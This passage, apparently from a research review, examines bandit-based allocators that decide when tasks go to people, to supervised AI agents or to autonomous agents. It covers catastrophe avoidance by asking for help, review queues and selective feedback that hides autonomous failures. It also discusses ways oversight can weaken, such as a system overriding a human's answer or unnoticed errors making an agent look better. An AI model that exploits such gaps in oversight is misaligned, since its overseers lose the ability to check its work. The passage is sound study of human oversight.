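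*Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) cites a proof that with model error of this kind, LinUCB's worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of tasks, so the average loss per task may never shrink. On the medical images, the best possible linear prediction of rewards yielded only 10% as much reward as the best linear classifier, yet all the versions of MixUCB gradually stopped querying for help. The Type III version, which relied most on predicting rewards, made the fewest queries.

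The gap also doesn't reflect how serious a failure would be. An estimate between 0.59 and 0.61 triggers no request, even if the roughly four in ten attempts that fail do serious harm. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) distinguishes a chatbot's wrong answer, which somebody can correct, from an agent's wrong action, such as a deleted record or a completed transaction. An early action of this kind can also determine which corrections remain possible. Lowering the threshold for high-stakes tasks would trigger more requests when the estimate is uncertain. A task with a well-measured 3% chance of charging customers twice would still trigger none, so tasks like that need a hard rule.

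MixUCB is also limited as an allocator because the person chooses from the same list of actions as the agent, so a person has nothing to add once the learner knows the best action. Engineers can do things the agent can't. If people remain better at some tickets, the allocator should keep sending them those tickets even when no uncertainty is left. To do this, it needs to include human-only work as an arm with its own estimated reward.

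An allocator has good reason to ask a person when it is uncertain. A company using this rule should also keep sending a small random share of confident decisions to people, because confidence is not necessarily a good reason to stop asking.

### Staying close to a trusted baseline

Conservative bandits hand tasks over for a different reason: the allocator can't yet explore again without risking more than the tolerated loss. It falls back on a trusted baseline instead, and if that baseline is human-only work, a person gets the task. To test whether an action is safe enough, the method from *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* adds the known reward from the rounds that followed the baseline to the lowest reward the confidence set allows for all its exploratory actions, including the new one.

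The constraint holds throughout the run with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The learner also falls back on the baseline only a finite number of times, so the extra regret from caution does not keep growing. In simulations with 100 actions and the tenth best as the baseline, the method met its constraint throughout the first 1,000 rounds, while the ordinary version often broke it, especially when the tolerated loss was small.

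That method requires the baseline's performance, or at least a bound on it. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) shows that a naive bound can block almost everything. Suppose the new option and the baseline have the same unknown value, between 0.50 and 0.70, and the new option must earn at least 95% of what the baseline earns. Comparing the new option's worst case with the baseline's best case gives $0.50 - 0.95 \times 0.70 = -0.165$, so the test rejects an option that is exactly as good as the baseline. Because the two values are equal, the real margin is at least $0.05 \times 0.50 = 0.025$, and a test that accounts for this accepts the option.

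Cheng simulated 256 runs of 200 rounds, each starting with 20 past results. The table gives the share of rounds in which the learner fell back on the baseline.

| Test for a new action | Past results from varied actions | Past results from the baseline only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds | 88.2% | 94.1% |
| Joint bound | 19.4% | 91.8% |
| Joint bound, with past decisions reassessed as data arrive | 0.5% | 12.1% |

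The right-hand column applies to a company that has always used people, because its records contain nothing about autonomous work. In that column, LinUCB without any safeguard broke the constraint in 16.4% of runs, and the guarded versions never did. The safeguards reduced the reward somewhat. The best guarded version scored 1.9% above the baseline, compared with 2.7% for unguarded LinUCB.

The guarantee concerns expected reward, not the result of any particular task, and Cheng did not test it on nonlinear rewards or changing conditions. A limit on the running total also lets the allocator use the surplus from a good month to take a risk on the payment change. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) prevents this with a stricter version, in which every choice must reach the required fraction of the baseline's expected reward.

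The constraint can also be too lenient in the long run. *Prudent-Banker* (2026) points out that it lets losses relative to the best policy grow in proportion to the number of tasks. The paper's method aims to keep the total loss relative to the baseline below a fixed limit, however many tasks there are.

### Asking for help to avoid catastrophe

If one error can't be made good, averages are the wrong thing to protect. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore treat the payoff $\mu_t$ on each task as the probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, and maximise the product

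$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t.$$

A learner with a 0.999 probability of avoiding catastrophe on each task has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without one. Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's, where the mentor is a person who, when asked, shows what they would do. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret, not just the average, to approach zero as the number of tasks grows. They also require the share of tasks on which the learner asks the mentor to approach zero.

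The learner never sees the payoffs, since nobody can observe the probability of a disaster that didn't happen. It relies instead on "local generalization", the idea that if it copies what the mentor did on a similar task instead of asking again, the added risk is at most proportional to the distance between the two tasks.

Even that is not enough in general. The proof divides the possible tasks into many small regions, each with its own correct action, so advice about one region is no help in another. If there are many more regions than requests for help, the learner has to guess in most of them. Any learner is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually if the share of tasks on which it asks for help falls to zero, even if the mentor never would.

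The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The method keeps weights on candidate policies and updates them by occasionally asking the mentor at random. It also asks whenever the current task is too far from every stored example in which the mentor took the action the method is about to take. No earlier ticket was both long and vague, so this distance check could work on the ticket above, where MixUCB's gap failed. If nobody recorded vagueness as a feature, neither method would detect that the ticket was unusual.

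The guarantee can require a lot of supervision. With five features, the bound on requests grows as $T^{21/22}$, which is about 6,600 for 10,000 tasks before constants and logarithms. The bound on regret shrinks as $T^{-1/11}$, so reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred billion times as many tasks. These are worst cases, but the theorem gives no practical schedule for removing supervision. It also guarantees only that the system's safety record will approach the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

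A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the guarantee to high reward in settings where actions have lasting effects. It compares the learner's performance with what the mentor would have achieved from the same starting point. This avoids a flaw in measures that judge each choice only from the current situation, which can give a learner perfect scores after it has ruined everything.

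*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proposes handing control to a mentor as soon as a defined bad event occurs. If that event is the catastrophe itself, the handover comes too late to prevent the first one, so a company would have to define an earlier warning sign, such as an attempt to delete a database. The theoretical agent is also uncomputable, so no program can implement it exactly. The guarantee fails if a mentor causes the bad event.

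### When the system may depart from the answer

In MixUCB, the person's choice takes effect even when the person is unreliable, which is why two versions lost to LinUCB on the synthetic data. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* removes that obligation. The system makes its own numerical prediction $h$. It then either uses that prediction or pays a fee for an expert's answer $M$, in which case the final prediction is

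$$\hat Y = M + g(M-h),$$

where $g$ is a correction learned from that expert's past answers and, at first, from other experts' too. Suppose the AI predicts that a ticket will take 10 hours, an engineer says 16, and the current correction removes half of any disagreement. The system records 13.

The system must fix $g$ before it sees the answer, so it can't choose how to adjust an answer after seeing it. But $g$ can still treat large disagreements differently from small ones. If the limits on $g$ are loose enough, it can remove the whole disagreement and restore the AI's original prediction.

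Correction makes an inaccurate expert worth consulting, provided the errors are predictable. An engineer who always underestimates by a third is as useful as an accurate one once the system has learned to correct the estimates. But correction also complicates learning, because early results reflect a poor correction as well as the expert's ability, and a naive system might stop consulting the expert too soon. The proposed method allows for this with an extra margin of uncertainty. Its regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}\log(T+1)$ if the best corrections and the expected errors follow the assumed linear models.

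On four test streams, the method's average cost, including fees, was 1.7% to 7.3% below that of the best of seven methods that used answers unchanged. On one weather dataset, the method asked for answers on 96% of tasks, but on only 0.1% after the fee was raised fiftyfold. The "experts" were simulated sensors and fixed prediction models, so these results don't show how people would respond.

People may well respond differently. The theory assumes that asking for an estimate doesn't affect the outcome, just as a forecast doesn't affect the weather. But an engineer who says a task will take 16 hours may then take 16. Engineers who learn that the system halves their disagreements also have a reason to exaggerate them. Finally, the method requires the true outcome after every task, which is realistic for temperatures but much less so for a change that an engineer advised against and nobody made.

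When the system can correct a person's answer, the person provides information instead of making the decision. A log could accurately record that the system consulted a person on 96% of tasks even though the system made the final decision on all of them. That is acceptable for an estimate of hours, but not for an approval in supervised mode, because a check that the system can correct afterwards is only advice. Where an oversight constraint requires a person's decision, the allocator should carry out that decision unchanged. If the person's past errors suggest a correction, the system can show it to them and let them decide whether to change their answer.

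## How do learned allocators perform with real people and in working systems?

Researchers have tested few learned allocators on real people. The tests of HAAS, MixUCB and the chatbot method of Montanari and colleagues all used simulated people.

Evidence from real people comes in three grades. The weakest comes from replay, in which researchers run an allocator on decisions that people made earlier. Live studies, in which people react to the allocator as they work, provide stronger evidence. The strongest comes from systems in daily use, where mistakes affect customers and staff.

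### Replaying recorded decisions

*Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2021) trains an allocator on records of past human decisions, which include the tasks, actions and rewards. A model learns to choose actions, and a router learns whether to send each new task to the model or to a person. The better versions train the model and router together, so that the model can specialize in tasks that people find hard.

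People's past choices were not random, so the training has to correct for them. It estimates the average reward of a new policy $\pi$ as

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i\,\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)},$$

where $r_i$ is the recorded reward and $\hat\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)$ is the estimated probability that a person would take action $a_i$ on that task. If engineers restarted a failed service in a quarter of similar cases and the new policy always would, each recorded restart counts four times. The correction fails if people acted on something the records leave out. Engineers who restart a service only after a colleague has told them the fault is minor will make restarting look safer than it is. Gao and colleagues assume there are no such hidden reasons, and they acknowledge that data alone generally can't establish this.

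Their tests on real decisions used labels from crowd workers. In one test, five workers had each judged the same short texts, with accuracies from 64% to 93%. The table shows the reward per 100 texts after deducting an amount for each human decision. The last column is calculated from the best worker's overall accuracy.

| Price per human decision | Random worker | Model alone | Router, random worker | Router that picks the worker | Best worker every time |
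|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.4 | 77.1 | 83.4 | 90.1 | 93 |
| 0.05 | 78.4 | 77.1 | 79.2 | 85.8 | 88 |
| 0.10 | 73.4 | 77.1 | 79.9 | 81.7 | 83 |
| 0.30 | 53.4 | 77.1 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 63 |

The router that picks the worker did well at low prices and sent nearly everything to the model at the highest price. But at the three lower prices, a company could have done slightly better by always asking the best worker, if that person had the time. The router never used the least accurate worker. At a price of zero, choosing at random among the other four would have scored about 88.5, so matching workers to texts added less than two points.

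On a set of images, with a price of 0.30, the jointly trained system earned a total reward of 79, compared with 67 for the model alone and 54 for people. That model was a neural network with only two hidden units. With eight hidden units, the model alone earned 78 and the joint system 86, so the gain from involving people fell from about 13 to 9. Current models are far stronger than either, so these 2021 gains are a poor guide to what a company would see now.

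Later replays have also been narrow, such as Wu and colleagues' test with one annotator's recorded answers. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) dealt with the problem of hidden reasons by collecting new records. Its 150 participants received one of four kinds of AI assistance, including none, in a quasi-random pattern. That makes the records much safer to learn from, but a recorded answer still can't change in response to a new allocator.

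### Studies with live participants

In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) asked people to answer 60 multiple-choice maths questions at three levels. Participants could answer a question themselves or hand it to a language model or a simulated "human agent" with the average accuracy of earlier participants. They earned 10 points for a correct answer, but lost 3 points for using the model and 7 for using the human agent. The allocator tracked each participant's unaided accuracy at each level and recommended an option based on expected accuracy and point deductions.

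In one condition, participants chose freely without advice. In another, they saw the recommendations but could ignore them. In a third, anyone who got a question wrong unaided also had to hand over the next question at that level. In the main study, the chosen agent's answer was final, but in a second version participants could override it.

| Condition | Correct, agent's answer final | Correct, override allowed |
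|---|---|---|
| Free choice, no advice | 58.1% | 61.6% |
| Advice | 61.4% | 61.5% |
| Advice and forced handover after an error | 65.2% | 66.3% |

Twenty people who worked without any agents scored 59.3%. Advice on its own helped a little when the agent's answer was final and made no difference when participants could override it. A fixed rule that sent college questions to the model and everything else to the human agent would have done as well, scoring about 62%. Most of the improvement came with the forced handovers, which Bhatt and colleagues think made people more alert. Forced handovers work in the opposite direction to an oversight constraint because they limit what the *person* may do, and some participants complained about having to hand over questions they could answer.

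Each condition in the main study had only 20 people, and the reported standard errors were about three points, so the gain from advice could easily be due to chance. The seven-point gap between forced handover and free choice is more promising, but it is less than two standard errors of the difference. The uncertainty may be somewhat smaller than reported, because the overall errors appear to pool those of the three levels without accounting for the larger number of questions.

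The paper also claims that orchestration, its term for choosing among agents, helps only if the agents differ in performance or cost. This is a theoretical result that the user study did not test. It holds because the choice makes no difference if all the agents perform equally well and cost the same on every task. But a difference between agents is not enough to justify a learned allocator. Bhatt and colleagues compare the best possible assignment with a random one, and in one of their examples the ratio between the two is about 2.4. Yet in that example a single agent is best on every type of task, and Wu and colleagues point out that such an agent should get all the work unless something limits it.

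Modiste is an earlier tool by some of the same researchers. In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested it with 80 people on images and exam questions. For each item, a contextual bandit either left the participant alone or showed some help, such as a model's answer. The bandit started with no information about the participant and learned from their mistakes as they worked. The researchers conclude that this personalization is useful when people benefit from the support.

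The image task suited the method because the researchers corrupted the pictures so that different kinds of help failed on different animals. Modiste also received immediate feedback on whether each answer was right, which few workplaces have. The participant always made the final decision, so the bandit did not have to determine whether the AI could work alone.

A much larger study, *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to a choice between human and AI control. Its 1,600 participants played a game in which they put out wildfires on a ten-by-ten grid. At each step, an AI agent scored the burning tiles from 0 to 1, and the player could choose only tiles that scored within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the best one, with a small random allowance. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the AI effectively makes the decision,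 and at $\varepsilon = 1$ the player can choose any burning tile.

The best margin was around 0.1. At that setting, about 30% fewer tiles caught fire than when people had a free choice. Players also beat the AI alone by 2.3%, although the AI was far better than unaided people. The 2.3% gain was statistically significant but may be slightly overstated, because the researchers picked the best margin from the same games they used to measure it.

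However, Straitouri and colleagues assigned the margins at random during play and ran the bandit on the results afterwards, so the evidence for the learning method still comes from replayed data. One of the bandit's searches used a budget of 30,000 games, nearly twice the 16,000 that people had played. The bandit also searched for a single margin for the whole game, whereas an allocator for tickets would need to vary the human role from task to task.

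### Meta's queue for human review

Meta has used a contextual bandit in daily operation to decide which posts its reviewers should see first. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 15,000 reviewers were checking more than two million items a day in December 2021. Many separate models flag posts for risks such as hate speech or nudity. Their scores are not directly comparable, and their reliability changes as users find new ways to avoid detection.

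The system works as follows.

1. Each risk model scores the post.
2. The bandit converts each score into a predicted severity, using past reviews of posts with similar scores. It adds a UCB bonus where that evidence is thin, and keeps the highest result.
3. The system combines severity with expected reach into an "integrity value": predicted future views plus a constant, multiplied by severity.
4. When a reviewer becomes free, the system picks a post according to how fast its integrity value is estimated to be changing.
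5. The reviewer decides how severe the violation is, and Meta removes the post if it breaks the rules. The bandit updates its estimates every five minutes and gives older reviews less weight.

This lets Meta add a new risk model without retraining everything else. For example, after a European Championship football final, Meta added one for emojis used in racist abuse of Black players. The bandit could learn from reviews how much weight to give the new scores, and reduce that weight when the trend passed.

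Meta compared the bandit with its previous ranking system in a 12-day test in August 2021 that covered more than two million reviews. With the same reviewer capacity, the bandit increased integrity value by 13% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%). Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the old system would have needed about 780,000 more hours of review a year to match it.

This is the best evidence that a contextual bandit can improve the use of human time in a large working system, though the interval includes a gain too small to matter. Integrity value depends on predicted views and reviewers' judgements, so a 13% increase doesn't mean that users encountered 13% less harmful content.

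Meta's bandit also makes a narrower decision than a task allocator does. It learns which posts are most worth reviewing, but not when the AI may act without human review. Other models remove clear violations automatically before the bandit ranks the rest, and a post that nobody reviews stays up. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes the same division and adds that some borderline posts go to reviewers after automatic removal, under criteria that include a manually set threshold.

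*Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) treats moderation as a choice between automatic removal and human review, which is closer to the full problem. This example serves to motivate the paper's algorithm and does not describe a deployed system.

### Alibaba's agents with fixed permissions

The Chinese online retailer Alibaba has tested AI agents that handle customer service chats under supervision, but with permissions set in advance. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2024 experiment with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. The company classed chats about standard issues as suitable for the AI. For 302 randomly chosen workers, an agent handled these chats while the worker supervised and could take over. Monitoring software also passed a chat to the worker if the customer seemed frustrated or the request went beyond the agent's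 abilities. The other workers handled every chat themselves.

Wang and colleagues do not describe the eligibility rule or the monitoring as learning from results. Their experiment provides evidence about supervised AI work and what a learned allocator might face, but not about how well such an allocator performs.

The AI-eligible chats became about 15% shorter, and their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who returned with the same problem within a week rose by 2.3 percentage points, but this increase was not statistically significant. An hourly analysis found a significant rise of 2.5 percentage points.

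Wang and colleagues then compared chats that the agent had started with similar ones handled entirely by people.

| What happened to the AI's chat | Share | Change in duration | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35% | −48% | −0.86 |
| Software passed on a request beyond the AI's abilities | 44% | +21% | None detected |
| Worker chose to take over | 12% | +10% | −0.52 |
| Software passed on a frustrated customer | 9% | +50% | −0.93 |

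The paper gives the first change in duration as −64.6%, because it reads a change in the logarithm as a percentage.

Some of the 0.93-point drop in the last row would probably have occurred with a person too, because the company did not assign chats to the four rows at random. The last row contains only customers who became frustrated, while the matched human chats only began in a similar way, and many of them will have gone well. The software may also have intervened too late. Workers sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions after these handovers.

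The first row is more informative because it covers chats where nobody had to step in, which should be the ones that suited the AI best. Customers were no more likely to return with the same problem, yet they rated the service much lower. An allocator would give the AI more of these chats if it were rewarded for speed and solved problems, but fewer if it were rewarded for ratings.

In the experiment, workers who supervised the AI also got slightly better ratings, by 0.09 points, on the chats they handled entirely themselves, and finished those chats about 2% faster. They switched away from these chats less often, probably because the AI had taken over some of the routine work. An ordinary bandit would not count this as a benefit of using the AI, because it credits each result only to the assignment of that chat.

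None of these studies shows a deployed system learning to choose among autonomous, supervised and human-only work, and none covers coding agents. A company could test such a system with an experiment modeled on Alibaba's. It could randomly assign some workers to a learned allocator and others to fixed permissions, under the same oversight constraints, then compare results across all of their work. Randomizing by worker would capture effects on human-only tasks that a comparison of individual chats could miss.

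## Which failures can the allocator not see?

An allocator learns only from failures that somebody notices. When an engineer writes or checks a change, the company usually finds out from a colleague or a test whether it works, but when an AI agent's change goes live unread, the company may not find out unless a customer complains. This is selective feedback, meaning that whether the company records a task's result depends on how the allocator assigned the task.

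In a hypothetical example, a company has put 1,000 similar tickets through autonomous mode and 1,000 through human-only mode. It counts every ticket without a reported failure as a success.

| Mode | Actual failures | Share noticed | Recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 100 (10%) | 30% | 30 (3.0%) |
| Human-only | 50 (5%) | 90% | 45 (4.5%) |

Autonomous mode fails twice as often as human-only mode, but its recorded failure rate is lower. Given these records, Thompson sampling would choose autonomous mode about 96% of the time. After 10,000 tickets in each mode at the same rates, it would do so almost every time. More data of the same kind only reinforces this choice, because the recorded failure rates settle at 3% for autonomous mode and 4.5% for human-only mode, while the true rates are 10% and 5%.

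In general, if mode $m$ fails at a rate $f_m$ and somebody notices a share $d_m$ of its failures, the allocator ranks modes by the product $f_m d_m$. It wrongly prefers autonomous mode ($A$) to human-only mode ($H$) whenever

$$1 < \frac{f_A}{f_H} < \frac{d_H}{d_A}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 3, so the agent could fail on almost 15% of tickets and still look better than the engineers. If the detection rates were equal, the ranking would be correct even if both rates were low.

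A change in detection can also look like a change in quality. Suppose the company adds a button for reporting problems, and the share of autonomous failures that customers report rises from 30% to 50%. The recorded failure rate rises from 3% to 5%, so the allocator moves work to people even though the agent has not gotten worse. Conversely, if the agent's mistakes became harder to spot, the allocator would give it more work.

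Leaving out the silent tickets doesn't help, because the only known autonomous results would then be 30 failures. Even when results go missing at random, as when some customers ignore a survey, leaving them out affects which mode a bandit tries. *Some performance considerations when using multi-armed bandit algorithms* (2022) simulated this for small clinical trials with two treatments. Methods that lean towards exploration kept assigning patients to the treatment with more missing results, because less was known about it. A task allocator could likewise send more work to autonomous mode because fewer of its results are reported.

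*Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome* (2024) presents versions of UCB that correct for missing results, including when a result's chance of going missing depends on the result itself. The correction requires information about how results go missing. Here, the company would divide 3% by the detection rate of 0.30, but it can't learn that rate from complaints alone.

### A review queue that never reaches some tasks

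Human review can supply the missing results, but when reviewers are scarce, the allocator's choices determine which results it gets. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024), later retitled *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*, models this for a social media platform. Each post has a visible type, such as text or video, and a hidden cost, which is positive if the post is harmful and negative if it is benign.

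1. It keeps or removes the post for now, according to the average cost of that type.
2. It decides whether to add the post to the review queue.
3. When a reviewer is free, it picks the next post from the queue.

The system finds out a post's cost only after a reviewer has finished checking it. The reviewer then reverses the initial decision if it was wrong, and the system learns from the result. The system's own choices cause the delay in this feedback, because every post it adds to the queue can hold up the results for others.

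Their basic method, BACID, assumes that the system already knows how harmful each type tends to be. It adds a post of type $k$ to the queue if

$$\beta\, r_k\, \ell_k \ge Q_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the expected loss per period from relying on the AI's decision, $\ell_k$ is the number of periods in which people will view the post, and $Q_k$ is the number of posts of that type already waiting. The constant $\beta$ sets how much congestion is acceptable. As in UCB-DPP, reviewers then work on the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed.

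Lykouris and Weng measure average regret per period against an idealised plan with limited reviewers but no waiting within each period. They construct a case in which sending reviewers nothing and sending them everything both produce regret that grows in proportion to the posts' lifetime. BACID's regret grows at most with the square root of the lifetime, and they prove that no fixed deterministic rule can achieve slower growth in general. In a simulation of 500,000 periods, review capacity dropped from nine to two for a fifth of the time. BACID stayed close to the idealised plan, while five policies that ignored the queue did much worse.

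The allocator can miss harmful content when it has to learn how harmful each type is. Lykouris and Weng prove that adding a UCB-style bonus to $r_k$, which makes poorly known types look more worth reviewing, can fail completely. In their example, half of all text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but people view a text post for 96 times as long. Even on the most optimistic estimate, reviewing a video prevents only about a fiftieth of the loss that reviewing a text post does. The text queue always stays longer, so reviewers almost certainly never see a video. With no data on videos, the system estimates their average harm as zero and leaves them all up.

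The bonus fails because it measures only how much a review could help with the post being considered. It leaves out that reviewing a single video would also improve the decision on every later video. Lykouris and Weng note that Meta's review bandit uses a similar bonus, though they don't test whether it has this fault.

Their remedy, OLBACID, reserves one place in the queue for learning. If the confidence interval for a type's average cost extends well to both sides of zero, the system doesn't know whether to keep or remove such posts. The next one takes the reserved place, if it is free, and goes to a reviewer ahead of everything else. The number of these reviews grows only with the logarithm of time. Up to logarithmic factors, average regret is at most of order

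$$\sqrt{K\ell} + \frac{K\ell}{\sqrt{T}}$$

for $K$ types, a longest lifetime of $\ell$ and $T$ periods, when $T$ is large compared with $\ell$. The second term is the price of learning and shrinks over time. A further version, COLBACID, predicts costs from a post's features and groups types by how long they take to review, so its bound doesn't grow with the number of types.

In a simulation of 100,000 periods, roughly 38,000 videos arrived. The bonus-only version reviewed none of them, while OLBACID learned early that videos were usually harmful. The damage was greatest when videos had an intermediate lifetime, because very short-lived videos did little harm and long-lived ones were reviewed anyway.

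At a software company, the equivalent of the unreviewed videos would be a common type of small ticket that the agent usually gets wrong. No single ticket justifies an engineer's time, so none are reviewed and the allocator gets no data on the failures. Reserving a review slot for such tickets would fix this and take little time.

### Stopping the reviews too soon

In the system of Saketos and colleagues, only deferred questions reveal whether the language model was right, and only once the expert reaches them in the queue. Their method, KL-PBD, sorts answers by how confident the model seems. In the experiments, the model answers each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agree with the most common one gives the confidence level. For each level, the method finds the lowest accuracy $q$ that still fits the completed reviews:

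$$n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat h, q) \le \ln T + \ln\ln T.$$

Here $n$ is the number of reviews at that level, $\hat h$ is the share of those answers that were right, and $\mathrm{kl}$ measures how poorly an accuracy of $q$ fits that share. The method then treats this lower bound as the model's true accuracy and decides whether to defer, given the queue.

The lower bound is very cautious at first. Over 100,000 questions, it is about 0.01 after three right answers out of three and 0.25 after ten out of ten. A perfect record reaches 0.70 after 39 reviews. With the costs in the main experiments, a bound of 0.70 is just high enough to end reviews at that level even when the expert is idle.

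Regret is measured against a policy that is given the accuracy at every level and faces the same queue. KL-PBD's regret grows with the logarithm of $T$ if each level's accuracy is clearly above or below the point at which deferral becomes worthwhile. In the worst case, it grows roughly as $\sqrt{KT}$ for $K$ levels. Saketos and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that these rates are close to the best possible.

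The experiments used questions from school maths (GSM8K), harder maths (NuminaMath) and medical exams (MedMCQA). The table gives the average regret over 100 runs of 100,000 questions with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. One unit of regret equals the loss from one wrong answer.

| Method | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+, a less cautious version | 35 | 108 | 40 |
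| Greedy: uses the average so far | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Takes the model's confidence at face value | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |

The greedy method fails because it can correct only one kind of mistake. If the first few reviews at some level are bad by chance, it keeps deferring, and further reviews correct the estimate. If they are good by chance, it stops deferring, so it gets no more reviews that could correct the estimate. The lasting mistakes therefore all overestimate the AI. With an even smaller model on NuminaMath, the greedy method's regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 across runs that differed only by chance. Runs with fewer deferrals tended to have more regret.

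Taking the model's confidence at face value works only if that confidence is informative. On the medical questions, when all 20 of Qwen3-4B's answers agreed, they were right 79% of the time. On NuminaMath, agreement among the smallest model's answers closely matched its accuracy, and relying on that agreement did slightly better than KL-PBD+ over 100,000 questions.

When the expert finished a review in only a fifth of rounds, methods that ignored the backlog of reviews had over 200 times the regret of KL-PBD+ on the medical questions. The experts in these tests were answer keys that never made a mistake. The reviewers in Lykouris and Weng's model are also always right, but real reviewers miss errors.

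A company can apply the basic principle by recording an unreviewed ticket as unknown instead of as a success. It can also use supervised tickets to learn how the agent would perform in autonomous mode, since the reviewer sees what the agent would have published. This requires recording the faults in the agent's draft, not just whether the corrected version worked.

### Features that nobody recorded

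Even if somebody noticed every failure, the allocator would learn only an average for each group of tasks it can tell apart. The regret figures of Saketos and colleagues, for example, leave out any loss from sorting answers into too few levels.

The 10% failure rate in the opening example could be the average of two very different rates. Suppose the agent fails on 2% of 800 plain tickets and 42% of 200 tickets that touch several parts of the code. Those 200 account for 84 of the 100 failures. If engineers fail on 5% of both kinds, giving them only those 200 would cut total failures from 100 to 26. An allocator with no record of which tickets touch several parts of the code can't assign them this way.

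*CADMAS-CTX* (Qiao, 2026) studies this problem for teams of AI agents that pass subtasks to one another, with no people involved. The system tracks each agent's success at each skill separately by context, such as easy or hard, standalone or dependent on other steps, and with or without tools. An agent's score is its estimated success rate minus half a standard deviation. The agent in charge hands over a subtask only if another agent's score exceeds its own by more than 0.05.

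Qiao tested separate records on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, using two agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. One agent made quick local edits and the other worked across a whole codebase. With a single score per skill, the quick editor's success on isolated issues led the allocator to give it chained issues too, and the team resolved only 8.4% of those. With separate records, the team resolved 24.8%. The resolution rate for isolated issues hardly changed, at 32.1% with a single score and 33.5% with separate records.

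Recording more features and forming smaller groups, the obvious response, leaves fewer results in each group. Suppose a company has 300 fully checked tickets from an agent that fails 10% of the time. Treating them as one group, the company can estimate the failure rate to within about 3 percentage points. If it splits them into 12 groups of 25, it can estimate each group's rate only to within about 12 points, and a group with a 10% failure rate has about a 1 in 14 chance of showing no failures. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps and tools, Qiao found that increasing the number of groups from three to 12 reduced accuracy from 44.2% to 39.5%.

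That result fits the arithmetic, but the GAIA figures are impossible with the printed number of tasks at each difficulty level. Even a perfect score on the middle level would bring the total to only 40%, not 44.2%. Swapping the counts for two of the levels would make the figures possible. Qiao also gives no margin of error for the 12-group result.

A compromise is to start a new group's estimate with a little evidence from a similar group. CADMAS-CTX adds at most about two imaginary results, based on the similar group's success rate. If the two groups' true rates differ by 0.40, the added results distort the estimate by at most 0.08 after eight real results, and by less as more real results come in. A company could therefore reasonably start with a few broad groups and split one when its results justify it.

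The groups also have to be labelled correctly. When Qiao made the labels on the software issues less accurate, the team still resolved 29.5% of the issues with 70% of labels correct. With 50% of labels correct, which is no better than guessing between two groups, it resolved 21.8%, slightly fewer than with no groups.

Subtracting for uncertainty has a drawback in CADMAS-CTX that it doesn't have in KL-PBD. In KL-PBD, a low estimate leads to a review, which supplies evidence about the model. In CADMAS-CTX, an agent with a low score doesn't get the subtask, so it may never produce the evidence that would raise its score. A good agent that fails its first few subtasks could be permanently excluded. Qiao claims that regret grows only logarithmically, but the argument relies on a guarantee for methods that *add* a bonus for uncertainty.

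Unrecorded features cause a further problem when people use them to decide which cases get checked, because the checked cases are then a poor guide to the rest. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of a child maltreatment hotline, where the outcome is known only for calls that a worker decides to follow up. Cases that look obviously safe to people may never be checked, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model can only extrapolate to such cases.

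Statistical methods help in some cases. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences in how people decide similar cases. If tickets reach a strict or a lenient engineer more or less by chance, the strict one's extra checks show what the lenient one lets through. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when the decision-maker knew things that were not recorded, the data may only narrow the answer to a range. Of the company's 1,000 autonomous tickets, 30 are known failures and 970 are silent, so without further assumptions the failure rate could be anywhere from 3% to 100%. An exact answer requires that every kind of task has some chance of being checked, and that this chance depends only on recorded features. A company can meet both conditions by choosing the checks at random.

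### Random audits

In a random audit, a program picks finished tickets at random and an engineer examines them thoroughly, whether or not anyone has complained. If the company audits 50 of its 1,000 autonomous tickets and finds five failures, it estimates a failure rate of 10%, plus or minus about 8 points. This casts serious doubt on the recorded 3%, but doesn't show that the agent is worse than engineers who fail 5% of the time. Auditing 200 tickets would halve the margin. Human-only tickets need audits too, because nobody knows their detection rate either.

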